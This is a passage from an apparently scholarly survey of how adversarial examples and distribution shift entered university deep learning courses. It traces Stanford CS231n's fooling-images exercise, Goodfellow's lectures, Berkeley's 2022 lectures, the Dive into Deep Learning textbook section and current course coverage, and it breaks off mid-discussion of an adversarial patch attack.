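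The next slides showed Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich images, along with images by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that are unrecognizable to people but that a network labels with more than 99% confidence. One slide used an example from 2011, before ConvNets became dominant in computer vision. It showed pictures that look different but have identical HOG features, an older, hand-designed summary of an image.

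Li and Karpathy then covered the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which had come out only that December, and illustrated it with the ten-feature example that Berkeley was still teaching in 2022. The Stanford and Berkeley slides use the same inputs and weights, but the fifth altered input is correct on the Stanford slide and wrong on the Berkeley one, probably because of a copying error.

According to the lecture's summary, students could "break" ConvNets, but the fault lay in the mathematical form of the models and the training objective, and had little to do with vision or ConvNets. The summary also included a prediction that deep learning would be the solution. Six years later, Levine still told students in his CS 182/282A slides that no known defense was bulletproof. The Stanford slides presented fooling a network as another use for the gradients that students had just learned to compute,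 and didn't mention attackers or safety.

Stanford's CS231n covered adversarial examples in a 2015 lecture, a year before the topic appeared on the course schedule. The 2015 schedule lists that lecture only as "Understanding and visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks".

Li and Karpathy also announced, on a slide about Goodfellow's paper, that its co-author Jon Shlens would speak to the class on March 2. The schedule confirms the date and lists Shlens's employer, Google Brain, but not his topic. The announcement's placement is weak evidence that the talk involved adversarial examples, since a Google Brain researcher could have talked to a vision class about many other things.

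### The fooling images exercise

The homework notebook was called *Visualizing and Breaking ConvNets*. According to a copy with one student's solutions, students downloaded a trained five-layer network and a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. The network classified only 37% of the validation images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing.

The first half of the notebook was about saliency maps. A saliency map shows how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in each pixel. To draw one, students had to change the network's code to return the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. This is a small change, because backpropagation needs only one more step to reach the pixels.

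The second half used the same gradient to fool the network. Let $x_0$ be the original photograph, $y$ the label the student wants the network to give, and $L(x,y)$ the loss when the network is told that $y$ is correct. The student looks for the image

$$x_f = \arg\min_x \Big( L(x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x-x_0\|_2^2 \Big)$$

The first term is small when the network gives the wanted label with high confidence. The second is a penalty that grows as the image moves away from the original, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Taking the gradient of the whole expression gives the update

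$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(x,y) + \lambda(x-x_0)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Ordinary training changes the weights to suit the images, and this exercise changes an image to suit the weights.

In the solved copy, $\alpha$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.00002, which multiply to 0.02. At every step, the penalty therefore undoes 2% of the accumulated change while the loss gradient pushes the image further. The loop stops when the network's confidence in the target label reaches a threshold, here 50%. By then the predicted label must have changed to the target, because the other 99 classes split the remaining probability.

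The target in the solved copy is "goldfish". In one run the student started from a photograph that the network had classified correctly, and in the other from random noise. The network's confidence that it was looking at a goldfish rose as follows:

| Step | Starting from a photograph | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| 15 | 11.0% | 31.3% |
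| 20 | 22.3% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 38.6% | over 50% |
| 30 | over 50% | |

The student writes about five lines of the loop, not counting the step counter and progress messages. The loop also needs little computation. Fooling one photograph took at most 30 steps, and each step needs the gradient for a single image. Training the network would require 50,000 such gradients for one pass through the data, because the training set has 500 images for each of the 100 classes.

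This attack is closer to the original method of Szegedy and colleagues than to FGSM, because it aims at a chosen label, takes many steps, and discourages large changes without forbidding them. With no fixed limit on the change, the exercise has no threat model in the strict sense. The notebook's automatic check tests only whether the confidence has passed the threshold, so a student with a badly chosen step size could pass with a visibly damaged picture. The notebook displays the original, the difference and the result side by side for the student to judge by eye.

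The run from random noise shows that a network forced to choose among 100 classes can assign high confidence to one of them even when the image belongs to none. This is a different kind of failure, because noise has no correct label and so the attack can't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Later versions of the exercise were simpler still. In the one that Georgia Tech used, students perform gradient ascent on the score $s_y$ of the target class,

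$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x s_y(x)$$

and stop as soon as the network is fooled. With many classes, this can happen well below 50% confidence, since the target only has to beat each of its rivals. A hint in the code of another version told students to expect success in fewer than 100 steps for most images. The Georgia Tech version uses SqueezeNet, a network small enough that students can do all the experiments on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

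### From one slide topic to a guest lecture

The 2016 schedule of Stanford CS231n lists "Adversarial fooling examples" under the February 3 lecture on visualization. By then the lecture also covered two new and popular techniques, DeepDream and style transfer. DeepDream exaggerates whatever a network faintly detects in a picture, so that clouds turn into dogs. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a chosen painting. Both keep the network fixed and change the image by gradient steps, as in the fooling exercise.

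*Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of notes on the 2016 lecture, records that the lecture was one of Karpathy's favorites to give. It repeated the ten-feature example and added an argument about why the attack works so well on images. A color image of the usual size is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, and real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Training makes the network behave well on that part, but elsewhere the network produces results by extending the roughly linear functions it has learned, with no training data to check them against.

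Karpathy also attacked a linear classifier for real photographs. Such a classifier has one list of weights per class, one weight for each number in the image, and the score is the sum of the products $w_i x_i$. Adding a small multiple $c$ of the goldfish weights to any picture raises its goldfish score by

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c\,w_i) = c\sum_i w_i^2$$

Each weight is multiplied by itself, so every term is positive or zero and the small contributions never cancel. In the lecture, adding a small amount of the goldfish weights was enough to make the classifier label the image a goldfish with 100% confidence. Karpathy had published a blog post on attacking such classifiers, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), two weeks after the first course's final projects were due.

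The notes on the 2016 lecture give a pessimistic account of defenses. One can train on adversarial examples but can always find new ones. Switching to a different kind of classifier helps somewhat, but the new one is worse at its ordinary job.

Stanford's CS231n spent the most time on adversarial examples in 2017. Its *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) lists them as a topic in the May 16 visualization lecture and as the subject of a guest lecture by Goodfellow two weeks later, "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training". They took up one full session and about a third of another, out of 17 sessions excluding the midterm.

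The guest lecture didn't become a regular part of the course. The invited speakers at Stanford CS231n (2018) were Karpathy and the vision researcher Jitendra Malik, and adversarial examples were again one of three items in the visualization lecture. The other two were feature visualization and inversion, and DeepDream and style transfer. In 2024, Stanford CS231n's *Schedule* listed the same three items in the same words, although much of the course had changed, with new lectures on transformers and self-supervised learning and a guest lecture on OpenAI's video generator Sora.

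### What Goodfellow's lecture added

Goodfellow developed this lecture for some time before he gave it at Stanford. Goodfellow (2015) presented slides with an early version at a deep learning summer school in Montreal in August 2015. The next year, Goodfellow (2016) gave a guest lecture at Berkeley titled *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, the same title he later used at Stanford.

The lecture's main argument is about what causes adversarial examples. Many people first guess that the cause is overfitting, meaning that a network with a huge number of parameters has learned accidental details of its training set. In the later CS 182/282A version, Levine draws three predictions from this guess. Different models should have different adversarial examples, since each has learned different accidental details. Simple models should be safe, because they have little capacity to learn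 such details. And the boundary between classes should be highly irregular near an adversarial example.

Results in the Montreal slides show that the first prediction is wrong. Goodfellow made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tried them on other models. A network with a different type of unit misclassified 99.4% of them and gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 85% of the time. Softmax regression, a simple linear model, misclassified 88.9%, which also counts against the second prediction. A shallow network built from radial basis functions misclassified only 36.8%. Such a network gives confident answers only near examples it has seen, which fits Goodfellow's explanation that models go wrong by extrapolating linearly too far.

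To test the third prediction, Goodfellow, David Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot mapped how a network classified altered versions of an image. Each map had an adversarial direction on one axis and a random direction on the other, with each point colored by the class the network gave it. Moving in the random direction made little difference, but moving in the adversarial direction took the image across a nearly straight boundary into another class. If overfitting caused adversarial examples, one would expect scattered pockets of error instead.

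Another slide shows three changes to an image, each with a straight-line (L2) size of 3.96. One turns the image into a genuine example of another class, one is random and doesn't change the class, and one turns it into what Goodfellow called a "rubbish class". Goodfellow noted that 3.96 was small and that the usual size was 7, which is the size of an FGSM attack that moves each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.25, because $0.25\times\sqrt{784}=7$. An attacker limited only by straight-line size could therefore change what the picture really shows, and the model would be right to change its answer. Limiting each pixel separately prevents the attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels.

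Goodfellow's lecture discussed attackers, which the visualization lecture did not. The Berkeley slides describe attacks on malware detectors and on image classifiers that Amazon and Google offered over the internet, as well as altered images that still fooled a classifier when shown to it through a camera. A slide marked as hypothetical adds attacks on self-driving cars, such as an object that a car mistakes for open road. Another slide lists twelve failed defenses, including adding noise, averaging several models and cleaning the image with a second network. In the Montreal version, Goodfellow had asked researchers to "use evidence, not speculation", because people often assumed, without testing, that some technique would fix the problem.

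Goodfellow had motives besides security. In both versions, he described a "universal engineering machine", a model that predicts how well a design will perform, combined with a search for the design with the best prediction. The search may find a design that fools the model instead of one that works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the same problem with learned reward functions. Goodfellow also presented adversarial training as a way to improve models that nobody is attacking. In an experiment on classifying news stories, it helped cut the error rate from 7.40% to 6.97%.

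Karpathy and Goodfellow also borrowed from each other. Karpathy taught Goodfellow's paper within two months of its release. By August, Goodfellow's slides included the linear classifier attacks from Karpathy's blog post.

### Ready-made tools

The last slide of the Berkeley lecture presents CleverHans, a free software library with standard implementations of the main attacks. It is named after the counting horse from an earlier slide. Goodfellow had recommended in Montreal that researchers fix a limit, run FGSM and report the error rate. With CleverHans, they no longer had to write the attack themselves, and results from different groups became easier to compare.

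Other software projects offered teaching material. The deep learning framework MXNet came with a demonstration, based on the FGSM paper, of how to fool a well-trained ConvNet. PyTorch, another framework, has an FGSM attack on handwritten digits among its official tutorials. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry turned a 2018 conference tutorial on robustness into an online text with runnable code.

These tools did not bring the topic into CS231n, where students were already writing their own attack in early 2015. They probably mattered more to teachers who wanted to go beyond the fooling exercise, which teaches one attack with no fixed limit and no defense. Adversarial training is harder to set as homework because PGD has to run inside the training loop, and working code saves a teacher much of the work of building and debugging the assignment.

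### Copies of the Stanford material

Teachers who reuse slides usually say so on the first page or in a footer, so some of the copying is easy to trace. Georgia Tech reused all of CS231n's assignment 3 as a homework, according to the homework's page. Students read the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, then completed exercises on saliency maps, fooling images and class visualizations, worth 10 points each. A second part on style transfer was worth 20, so fooling images made up a fifth of the assignment.

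In the UC San Diego slides *Visualizing Networks, Fun Applications*, Su credited "Stanford CS231n, L13". The lecture number matches the visualization lecture in the 2018 schedule. The exercise in the slides is to start from any image, pick any class, and repeatedly modify the image to maximize that class until the network is fooled. Su added a limit on the change and also covered FGSM and attacks that alter only one small patch of the picture.

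The recipe appears word for word in slides from the University of Massachusetts, whose footers show that the material was borrowed several times. A footer from October 2021 lists Erik Learned-Miller as adapting slides by Li, Karpathy and Justin Johnson. In a footer from November 2024, Maji and Gan (2024) thank Li, Jiajun Wu and Learned-Miller. Karpathy's name in the older footer suggests that those slides came from a version of the Stanford course before 2017, because the 2017 instructors were Li, Johnson and Serena Yeung. Massachusetts students in 2024 therefore saw much the same ostrich examples as Stanford students in 2015.

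Nearly every slide in the University of British Columbia's *Visualizing CNNs*, including the one on fooling images, has a credit to the Stanford team. The credits all misspell Fei-Fei Li's name in the same way, so somebody probably wrote one and pasted it throughout. The National University of Singapore's computing school has the original slides, *Visualizing and Understanding* by Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017), on its website rather than an adapted version.

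The recorded lecture also spread the topic. Khapra acknowledged Karpathy's video in *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks, Guided Backpropagation, Deep Dream, Deep Art*, a lecture for a deep learning course at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Khapra's full title ends with "Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks".

For some courses, the only evidence of borrowing from Stanford is that the material is similar. At the University of Washington, the agenda of Krishna and Kusupati (2023) covers filters, saliency, gradient ascent and then adversarial perturbations, in nearly the same order as Stanford's. Their slide on first-layer filters has the same title and the same three references as the one Su took from Stanford.

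All these courses took adversarial examples from a larger set of material on visualization. A teacher who wanted the pictures of filters and saliency maps also got the fooling images, unless they chose to leave them out. This may be why the topic reached some courses with rather different subjects, such as the British Columbia course on combining vision, language and sound, and Su's general computer vision course.

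### Copies of Goodfellow's lecture

Goodfellow's slides spread separately. *Adversarial Training* (Arulraj, 2019), a lecture in a data analytics course at Georgia Tech, is based on them. The five questions in its overview are almost exactly those in Goodfellow's 2016 Berkeley slides, and most of the slides follow in the same order. To explain what causes adversarial examples, Goodfellow put two drawings side by side, one for overfitting and one for excessive linearity. Arulraj's slides mistakenly give both drawings the overfitting heading, which hides the contrast between them.

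Levine's 2021 lecture at Berkeley credits Goodfellow on several slides and borrows his clever horse example and his argument that overfitting does not explain adversarial examples. Levine combined this material with distribution shift and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), which made the lecture about generalization, with adversarial examples as its most vivid case. At the University of Toronto, Guerzhoy's *Generalization and Adversarial Examples* (2023) credits both Levine and Goodfellow. Much of its text is Levine's, including the joke that when a network behaves like a clever horse, the fault lies with whoever asked it the wrong question.

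Some teachers drew on both Stanford's slides and Goodfellow's. In *Understanding and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks*, a lecture for a deep learning course at Hacettepe University in Turkey, Erdem (2023) named six sources, including CS231n, Goodfellow's talk, and a later course by Justin Johnson, who had taught CS231n. After some material on transfer learning, the lecture covers visualization, the main subject of the Stanford lecture, and then adversarial examples and adversarial training, the two subjects in the title of Goodfellow's talk.

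The credits don't show what share of courses borrowed material, because a teacher who wrote a lecture from scratch had nobody to credit, which makes that lecture harder to find. Some teachers also drew on other sources. For *Adversarial Neural Networks*, a lecture in a Harvard data science course, Glickman and Protopapas took material from presentations by four people at Harvard and by Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google Brain. That route still leads back to Google, where Szegedy, Goodfellow and Shlens had done much of the early work.

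Toronto had taken up the technique of optimizing a network's input from Stanford by 2016, though a 2019 lecture there might make it look like another exception. That lecture, "Optimizing the Input", presents the technique as the subject and fooling a network as one possible use of it. In an earlier introductory machine learning course, Guerzhoy (2016), in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, used slides from Karpathy to explain how to change an input by gradient steps to raise a network's output for one class. The slides show the resulting pictures but don't cover fooling the network. Guerzhoy gave adversarial examples a lecture of their own seven years later.

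## How did distribution shift enter deep learning courses?

Distribution shift entered deep learning courses by several routes, all harder to trace than the copying of Stanford's slides. An open textbook covered it from an early version onward. At Berkeley and MIT, researchers who had helped build test sets for it taught it in general deep learning courses. Other teachers introduced it alongside fairness, learning theory or data quality.

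### A textbook section that kept growing

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2023) is a free online textbook that combines explanation, mathematics and runnable code. The project dates from 2018, according to GitPedia's *D2l en*. The book's section on distribution shift exists in at least three undated versions. Their order is clear because each keeps most of the previous text and adds to it.

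The earliest, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment*, teaches mostly through stories. One author recounts the startup's blood test in the first person, as an experience from consulting. In another story, a company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. In a third, the builders of a filter for indecent pictures collected training examples from Reddit, where skilled photographers had taken many of the pictures, and the filter did poorly on ordinary ones.

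The early version already included the main correction method, which uses a classifier's odds as importance weights. It also pointed out that generative adversarial networks, a popular way to produce artificial images, rely on a similar classifier. This connected an old statistical problem to a topic that deep learning students were likely to encounter anyway.

| | *Environment* | *Environment and Distribution Shift* |
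|---|---|---|
| Kinds of shift | Covariate, concept | Covariate, label, concept |
| Proof that no method handles every shift | No | Yes |
| Corrections | Weights for covariate shift, retraining or updating for concept shift | The same, plus weights for label shift |
| Ethics | None | Fairness and feedback loops |
| Exercises on shift | Build a detector, build a corrector, say what happens to the weights when the two datasets are very different | Build a detector, build a corrector |

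*Considering the Environment*, a middle version from Dive into Deep Learning, has most of the additions. It opens with a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, so using the model causes the shift. The latest version adds a similar case from policing. Patrols go where the model predicts crime and find more crime there because they are looking for it, and the resulting data raises the model's next prediction for that area.

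A reader on the Apache MXNet forum pointed out that a fraction in the derivation had the wrong denominator and that the condition for an infinite weight was reversed. Later versions fixed both errors.

The section also moved. It was number 3.16 in the early version, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2020) had it in the chapter on multilayer perceptrons, the simplest deep networks. The current contents list has it at 4.7, at the end of the chapter on linear classification and just before multilayer perceptrons. A student who reads in order therefore learns about distribution shift before building a first deep network, which is possible because the material requires nothing more advanced than logistic regression. The section is also easy to skip, and *Dive into Deep Learning* tells impatient readers that nothing later depends on the technical half.

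The Dive into Deep Learning project reports that 500 universities in 70 countries have adopted the book, including Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Cambridge, but some of them may never assign section 4.7, which covers distribution shift. In fall 2022, for example, a deep learning course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison assigned chapters 7 and 10 for a lecture on network architectures but used research papers to teach distribution shift.

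### What Lipton's research added

Zachary Lipton, one of the book's four authors, does research on label shift. Class Central's *Robust Deep Learning Under Distribution Shift* outlines a talk he gave at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science. The outline lists feedback loops, the impossibility of learning without assumptions, label shift, and a way to estimate label shift from a classifier's confusion matrix. The later versions of the textbook section cover all four topics. Of these, the early version covers only feedback loops.

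Lipton's research probably explains much of how the section grew, but not why the book covered shift in the first place, since the early version dealt only with covariate and concept shift. The consulting story suggests a simpler reason, which is that at least one author had seen a company waste a lot of money on the problem.

The label shift method is the most technical thing in the section, and the textbook's account of it contains a slip. A confusion matrix $C$ records how often a classifier gives each prediction for each true label. The textbook defines $c_{ij}$ as the fraction of all validation examples with true label $j$ and prediction $i$. It then finds the new label frequencies $p(y_j)$ by solving

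$$\sum_j c_{ij}\,p(y_j) = \mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the fraction of new inputs that the classifier labels $i$. In the *Environment and Distribution Shift* discussion thread, a reader objected that the equation only works if every column of $C$ adds up to 1.

The reader is right, as the earlier clinic example shows. The classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the validation patients were sick, the entries of $C$ by the textbook's definition are 0.45 and 0.05 in the first row and 0.05 and 0.45 in the second. At the new clinic the classifier flags 26% of patients, and solving the equation gives 0.4 for sick and 1.6 for healthy. These are the importance weights, 0.2/0.5 and 0.8/0.5, which the textbook's next step was supposed to compute. They can't be frequencies, because they add up to 2.

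Another reader asked why the blood test was a case of covariate shift when, by the book's own rule, diseases cause symptoms and so call for label shift. The example doesn't fit label shift, which requires healthy people to look the same in both datasets, because healthy students don't look like healthy older men. But it isn't a clear case of covariate shift either, since the training data had hardly any healthy older men to give more weight to.

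### Berkeley's three lectures in 2022

In 2021, Levine spent a few minutes on distribution shift at the start of a lecture on adversarial examples in CS 182/282A, Berkeley's deep learning course. For the following year's course, UC Berkeley's *Designing, Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists a separate lecture on distribution shift (March 28), followed by lectures on robustness (March 30) and adversarial examples (April 4). These were three of the 17 listed lectures, excluding exam reviews. The professor was Marvin Zhang, according to Raman's student notes, *CS 182 Lecture Notes, Spring 2022* (2022).

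The March 28 slides open with the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, which the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani called "the big lie of machine learning". Zhang told students that distribution shift is the norm in the real world and often harmless, but that it can damage a model's calibration and fairness as well as its accuracy.

The lecture then covered ways to make image classifiers more robust. One was to train larger models on larger and more varied datasets. The slide put "robustness" in quotation marks because, as Raman explains in the notes, a bigger training set may simply contain more pictures like those in the test, so that the test is no longer much of a shift. Another way was to alter the training images heavily, as PixMix does by mixing in pictures of fractals. Among models trained without extra data, the best results at the time came from networks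 that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

Zhang also taught a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The anomaly score of an input is

$$-\max_k\, p_\theta(y=k\mid x)$$

so a picture that the model labels with 99% confidence scores −0.99, and one where its best guess gets 40% scores −0.4, which is higher and therefore more suspicious. This worked reliably for classifiers of images, text and speech, but it could not detect adversarial examples. That is unsurprising, given how confident networks are about them. The slides also warned against judging a detector by its accuracy. If one input in a hundred is an anomaly, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

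The second lecture, UC Berkeley's *Robustness, invariance, and adaptation* (2022), covered what a model can gain from knowing where its data came from. Zhang described importance weighting as principled and easy to understand, but said deep learning researchers rarely use it. For inputs such as images, the two densities are generally too hard to estimate, which makes the weights unreliable. The alternative was to work with the features a network learns. In a method by Ganin and Lempitsky, a second classifier is trained to tell from the features whether an image came from the old setting or the new one, while the network is trained to produce features that make the classifier fail. The textbook's method trains the same kind of classifier but uses its outputs as weights.

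A different approach applies when the training data contains several groups, some of them rare. Write $\mathbb{E}_d[\ell]$ for the expected loss on group $d$. Ordinary training minimizes an average in which common groups count most. Group robustness lets an adversary choose the proportions $p_1,\dots,p_D$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p_1,\dots,p_D}\;\sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\,\mathbb{E}_d[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

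The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this amounts to minimizing the loss on the worst group. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset are on water, where the model errs on 2% of them, and 5% are on land, where it errs on 40%. The average error is only 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, but the worst-group error is 40%. Zhang taught that showing the model more examples of the rare groups or fewer of the common ones was a very simple and very effective remedy.

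On one lecture slide about the more elaborate methods, Zhang asked "Do these frameworks buy us anything?" and cited work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Zhang concluded that nobody had yet established what these methods gain in practice over careful ordinary training.

The third lecture began with models that adapt after release. One simple method uses the new data to recompute the averages that a network relies on to rescale its internal signals. For label shift, the slides recommended adjusting the classifier's thresholds and cited a 2018 paper by Lipton and colleagues.

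CS 182/282A then turned to adversarial examples, where the shift is "no longer a natural consequence of the real world being complicated". Students had already met an adversary who changes the proportions of groups, so an adversary who changes pixels was a small step. The slides taught FGSM, PGD and adversarial training. They also showed the effect of changing the activation function, the simple nonlinear step between a network's layers. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had 26.41% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner, and 35.51% with a smooth one. Smooth functions probably help because they give more useful gradients, both to the attack that generates the training examples and to the training itself.

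These figures date from 2022, as does the lecture's judgment that models could resist imperceptible changes but not visible ones. Zhang also told students that other researchers broke most proposed defenses within weeks. The slides cite research papers throughout but no other courses, even for the ten-feature example that Stanford had used in 2015.

### What benchmarks gave teachers

Teachers can make adversarial examples themselves with a few gradient steps, but to teach distribution shift they need a second dataset that differs from the first in some realistic way. Few standard datasets of this kind existed for deep learning until about 2019.

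The Berkeley slides show five test sets built around ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. One, ImageNet-C (2019), contains images with corruptions such as noise and blur. All five use ImageNet's classes or a subset of them, so anyone with a trained ImageNet classifier can test it on them without further training. Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, trying to follow the original procedure. Models did worse on it, though the researchers hadn't meant to make it harder.

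Zhang asked students whether such test sets represent the problems that practitioners face. WILDS (2021) was an attempt to represent those problems better. In each of its datasets, the training and test examples differ in a way that occurs in practice. A model might be trained on medical images from some hospitals and tested on images from another, or trained on wildlife photographs from some cameras and tested on photographs from cameras elsewhere. Other datasets vary the country, the year, the users who write product reviews, or the demographic groups that online comments mention. In a lecture at Penn, Wong said that WILDS had ten datasets and showed why averages mislead, using the example of a content moderation model with "92.2% average test accuracy, but…". The slide cited a 2019 paper on unintended bias in text classifiers. Although the accuracy figure is now only of historical interest,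 checking each group separately is still useful.

Several WILDS authors also taught distribution shift, including Zhang, Levine, Chelsea Finn and Sara Beery. Levine taught CS 182/282A in 2021, and Zhang taught it in 2022 with guest lectures by Finn and Levine. Beery taught distribution shift at MIT. This may be the closest parallel to CS231n's role for adversarial examples, except that distribution shift spread through a shared dataset and the people who had built it.

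WILDS may also have a link to safety funding. Its last author, Percy Liang, had a four-year Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety research that began in 2017. The grant period overlapped with the work on WILDS, but that doesn't show that the grant paid for any of it.

Beery (2024) explicitly linked distribution shift to safety in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a lecture for MIT's general deep learning course. Beery showed students the section on distributional change from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then covered adversarial examples, followed by natural shifts. In MIT OpenCourseWare's transcript, Beery says that one of the main reasons self-driving cars are not in use at scale is that there is no good way to guarantee that models are robust. The safety agenda had therefore reached at least one core course by 2024, eight years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published.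 By then, the textbook and Berkeley were already teaching the topic without it.

### Other courses, other headings

At the University of Southern California, Robin Jia taught adversarial examples and distribution shift together as a "reality check", after lectures on how well models perform. Jia planned to cover both on one day in April (*Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, 2023). USC's 2024 schedule gives each topic its own slot in the second-to-last week of classes in a broad introduction to machine learning.

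In *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Jia (2024) taught attack and defense and left two results about linear models as homework: that FGSM is the best possible attack on such a model, and that adversarial training with FGSM guards against that attack. Two days later, *Spurious Correlations and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Jia, 2024) gave the examples of a husky that a model calls a wolf because of the snow, and a pneumonia detector that relied on the metal tokens technicians place on patients, much like Levine's example of scanner marks. Jia told students that there was a lot of research but "no guaranteed solutions", and advised them to test models on data from outside the training distribution. Most of the lecture was about fairness, which is related because a model can learn unwanted patterns about people in the same way that it learns to associate snow with wolves.

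Jia also received one of the robustness grants in the earlier table, so safety funding may have helped here, although Jia might well have taught the topics anyway.

The Wisconsin course covered the subject in two units. On its fall 2022 schedule, a unit on trustworthy deep learning covered unfamiliar inputs, adversarial robustness and group robustness. A month later, a unit on the theory of generalization included a session called "Generalization under distributional shift", alongside sessions on why very large networks overfit less than classical theory suggests. One of the papers for the distributional shift session showed that fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model, can distort the model's features and make it do worse on out-of-distribution data.

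Courses and books about deploying models tend to treat distribution shift as a fault in the data. MIT's *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* covers it with two other common defects of real datasets. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka describes covariate shift as a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in production, which engineers first detect and then correct with importance weights. This approach is meant to help engineers keep a product working, and it involves no attacker and little discussion of safety.

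Teachers did copy some slides on distribution shift, as Guerzhoy did with Levine's. For *Trustworthy ML*, a lecture in another machine learning course at USC, Yogatama (2024) used slides from a colleague, Vatsal Sharan. Those slides put spurious correlations and distribution shift first in a list of challenges and adversarial examples third. A 2022 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania also put distribution shift before adversarial attacks.

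### Why there is no standard exercise

None of these courses is known to have an exercise on distribution shift that others copied as widely as Stanford's exercise on fooling images. Berkeley's course may have assigned an exercise on shift, but its public page lists only homework due dates.

Two programming exercises in the textbook ask readers to build a covariate shift detector and a covariate shift corrector. Both have stayed in the book from the early version to the latest. They come with no dataset, starting code or test of success, and the only hint for the detector is to build a classifier. Some readers in the discussion thread needed more guidance. One wondered whether low accuracy at telling cats from dogs was supposed to indicate shift. Another suggested training a second model on both datasets combined and comparing it with the first, then asked how different the two models would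 have to be.

The intended answer is probably to use the classifier from the correction method, which tries to tell old inputs from new ones. If its accuracy is no better than 50% on an even mix of old and new inputs it hasn't seen, it has detected no shift. This is a manageable assignment, and practitioners use the same procedure under the name "adversarial validation". But the procedure can only show that the inputs have changed, and many changes are harmless.

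The corrector is harder to turn into a satisfying exercise. If the old images are photographs and the new ones are cartoons, the detector can separate them perfectly, so every photograph gets a weight close to zero and the corrector is useless. The early version had an exercise on this problem, in which students considered what happens to the weights when the training and test sets are very different. A later version replaced it with a question about what else, besides shift, affects how well the empirical risk approximates the risk.

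Stanford's exercise avoids all these difficulties because it works with any trained network and any photograph, and a program can check the answer. An exercise in which students run a trained classifier on ImageNet-C would also be easy to grade, but they would write almost no new code and would see the classifier's accuracy drop, with no dependable way to raise it again.

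## How standard are the two topics now?

Adversarial examples are still common in core deep learning courses, but they usually get only part of a lecture, and some courses no longer list them. Few course schedules mention distribution shift, although some textbooks have a chapter on it.

A topic counts as standard here if most core courses name it and most of the textbooks they use have a section on it. The time spent on it matters too, since a topic can stay in a course for years with only a handful of slides. The comparison below covers eleven core courses from 2025 and 2026, which were not chosen at random. Several were included because they had taught adversarial examples before. Those courses can drop the topic but can't newly adopt it, so the sample is more likely to show decline than growth. A schedule may also omit material that is in the slides, so a course that lists neither topic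 may still spend a few minutes on one.

### Courses that still teach them

MIT's general deep learning course is the only one in the sample that lists both topics by name. In *6.7960 Deep Learning* (2025), the November 4 lecture covers out-of-distribution generalization, "with a focus on adversarial robustness and distribution shift". Sara Beery taught it, as she had in 2024. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization* (2024) describes the earlier lecture in much the same terms, and the site's required reading included an introduction to adversarial examples by Aleksander Mądry and Ludwig Schmidt. Sessions lasted an hour and a half, according to the syllabus in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Deep Learning* (2024). Two days after the 2025 lecture, Beery taught transfer learning, including domain adaptation, which means making a model work on data from a new setting.

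A full lecture can cover much more than pictures of fooled networks. *Adversarial Attacks* (Shafi, 2026) is a lecture from DS 4400, a general machine learning course at Northeastern University. It starts with stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It then covers threat models, FGSM, PGD, attacks that transfer between models, adversarial training, and two attacks that few core courses include.

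One is by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Let $Z_j(x)$ be the score the network gives class $j$ before it turns the scores into probabilities, and let $\tilde y$ be the wrong class the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\,g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j\ne \tilde y} Z_j(x') - Z_{\tilde y}(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $g$ measures how far the attacker's target class scores below the highest-scoring other class. If the network scores an image 5 for "cat" and 2 for "goldfish", and the attacker wants "goldfish", then $g$ is 3. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal and stops falling once "goldfish" leads by $\kappa$, after which the search can improve only by making the change to the image smaller. The constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets relative to keeping the change small. Shafi's slide uses $y$ for the target class,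 although $y$ is the true label in the rest of the lecture. A student who read it as the true label would get an attack that makes the model more confident in the right answer.

The other attack uses a visible patch, such as a printed sticker:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\ell(f(A(p,x,t,l)),\,y)\big]$$

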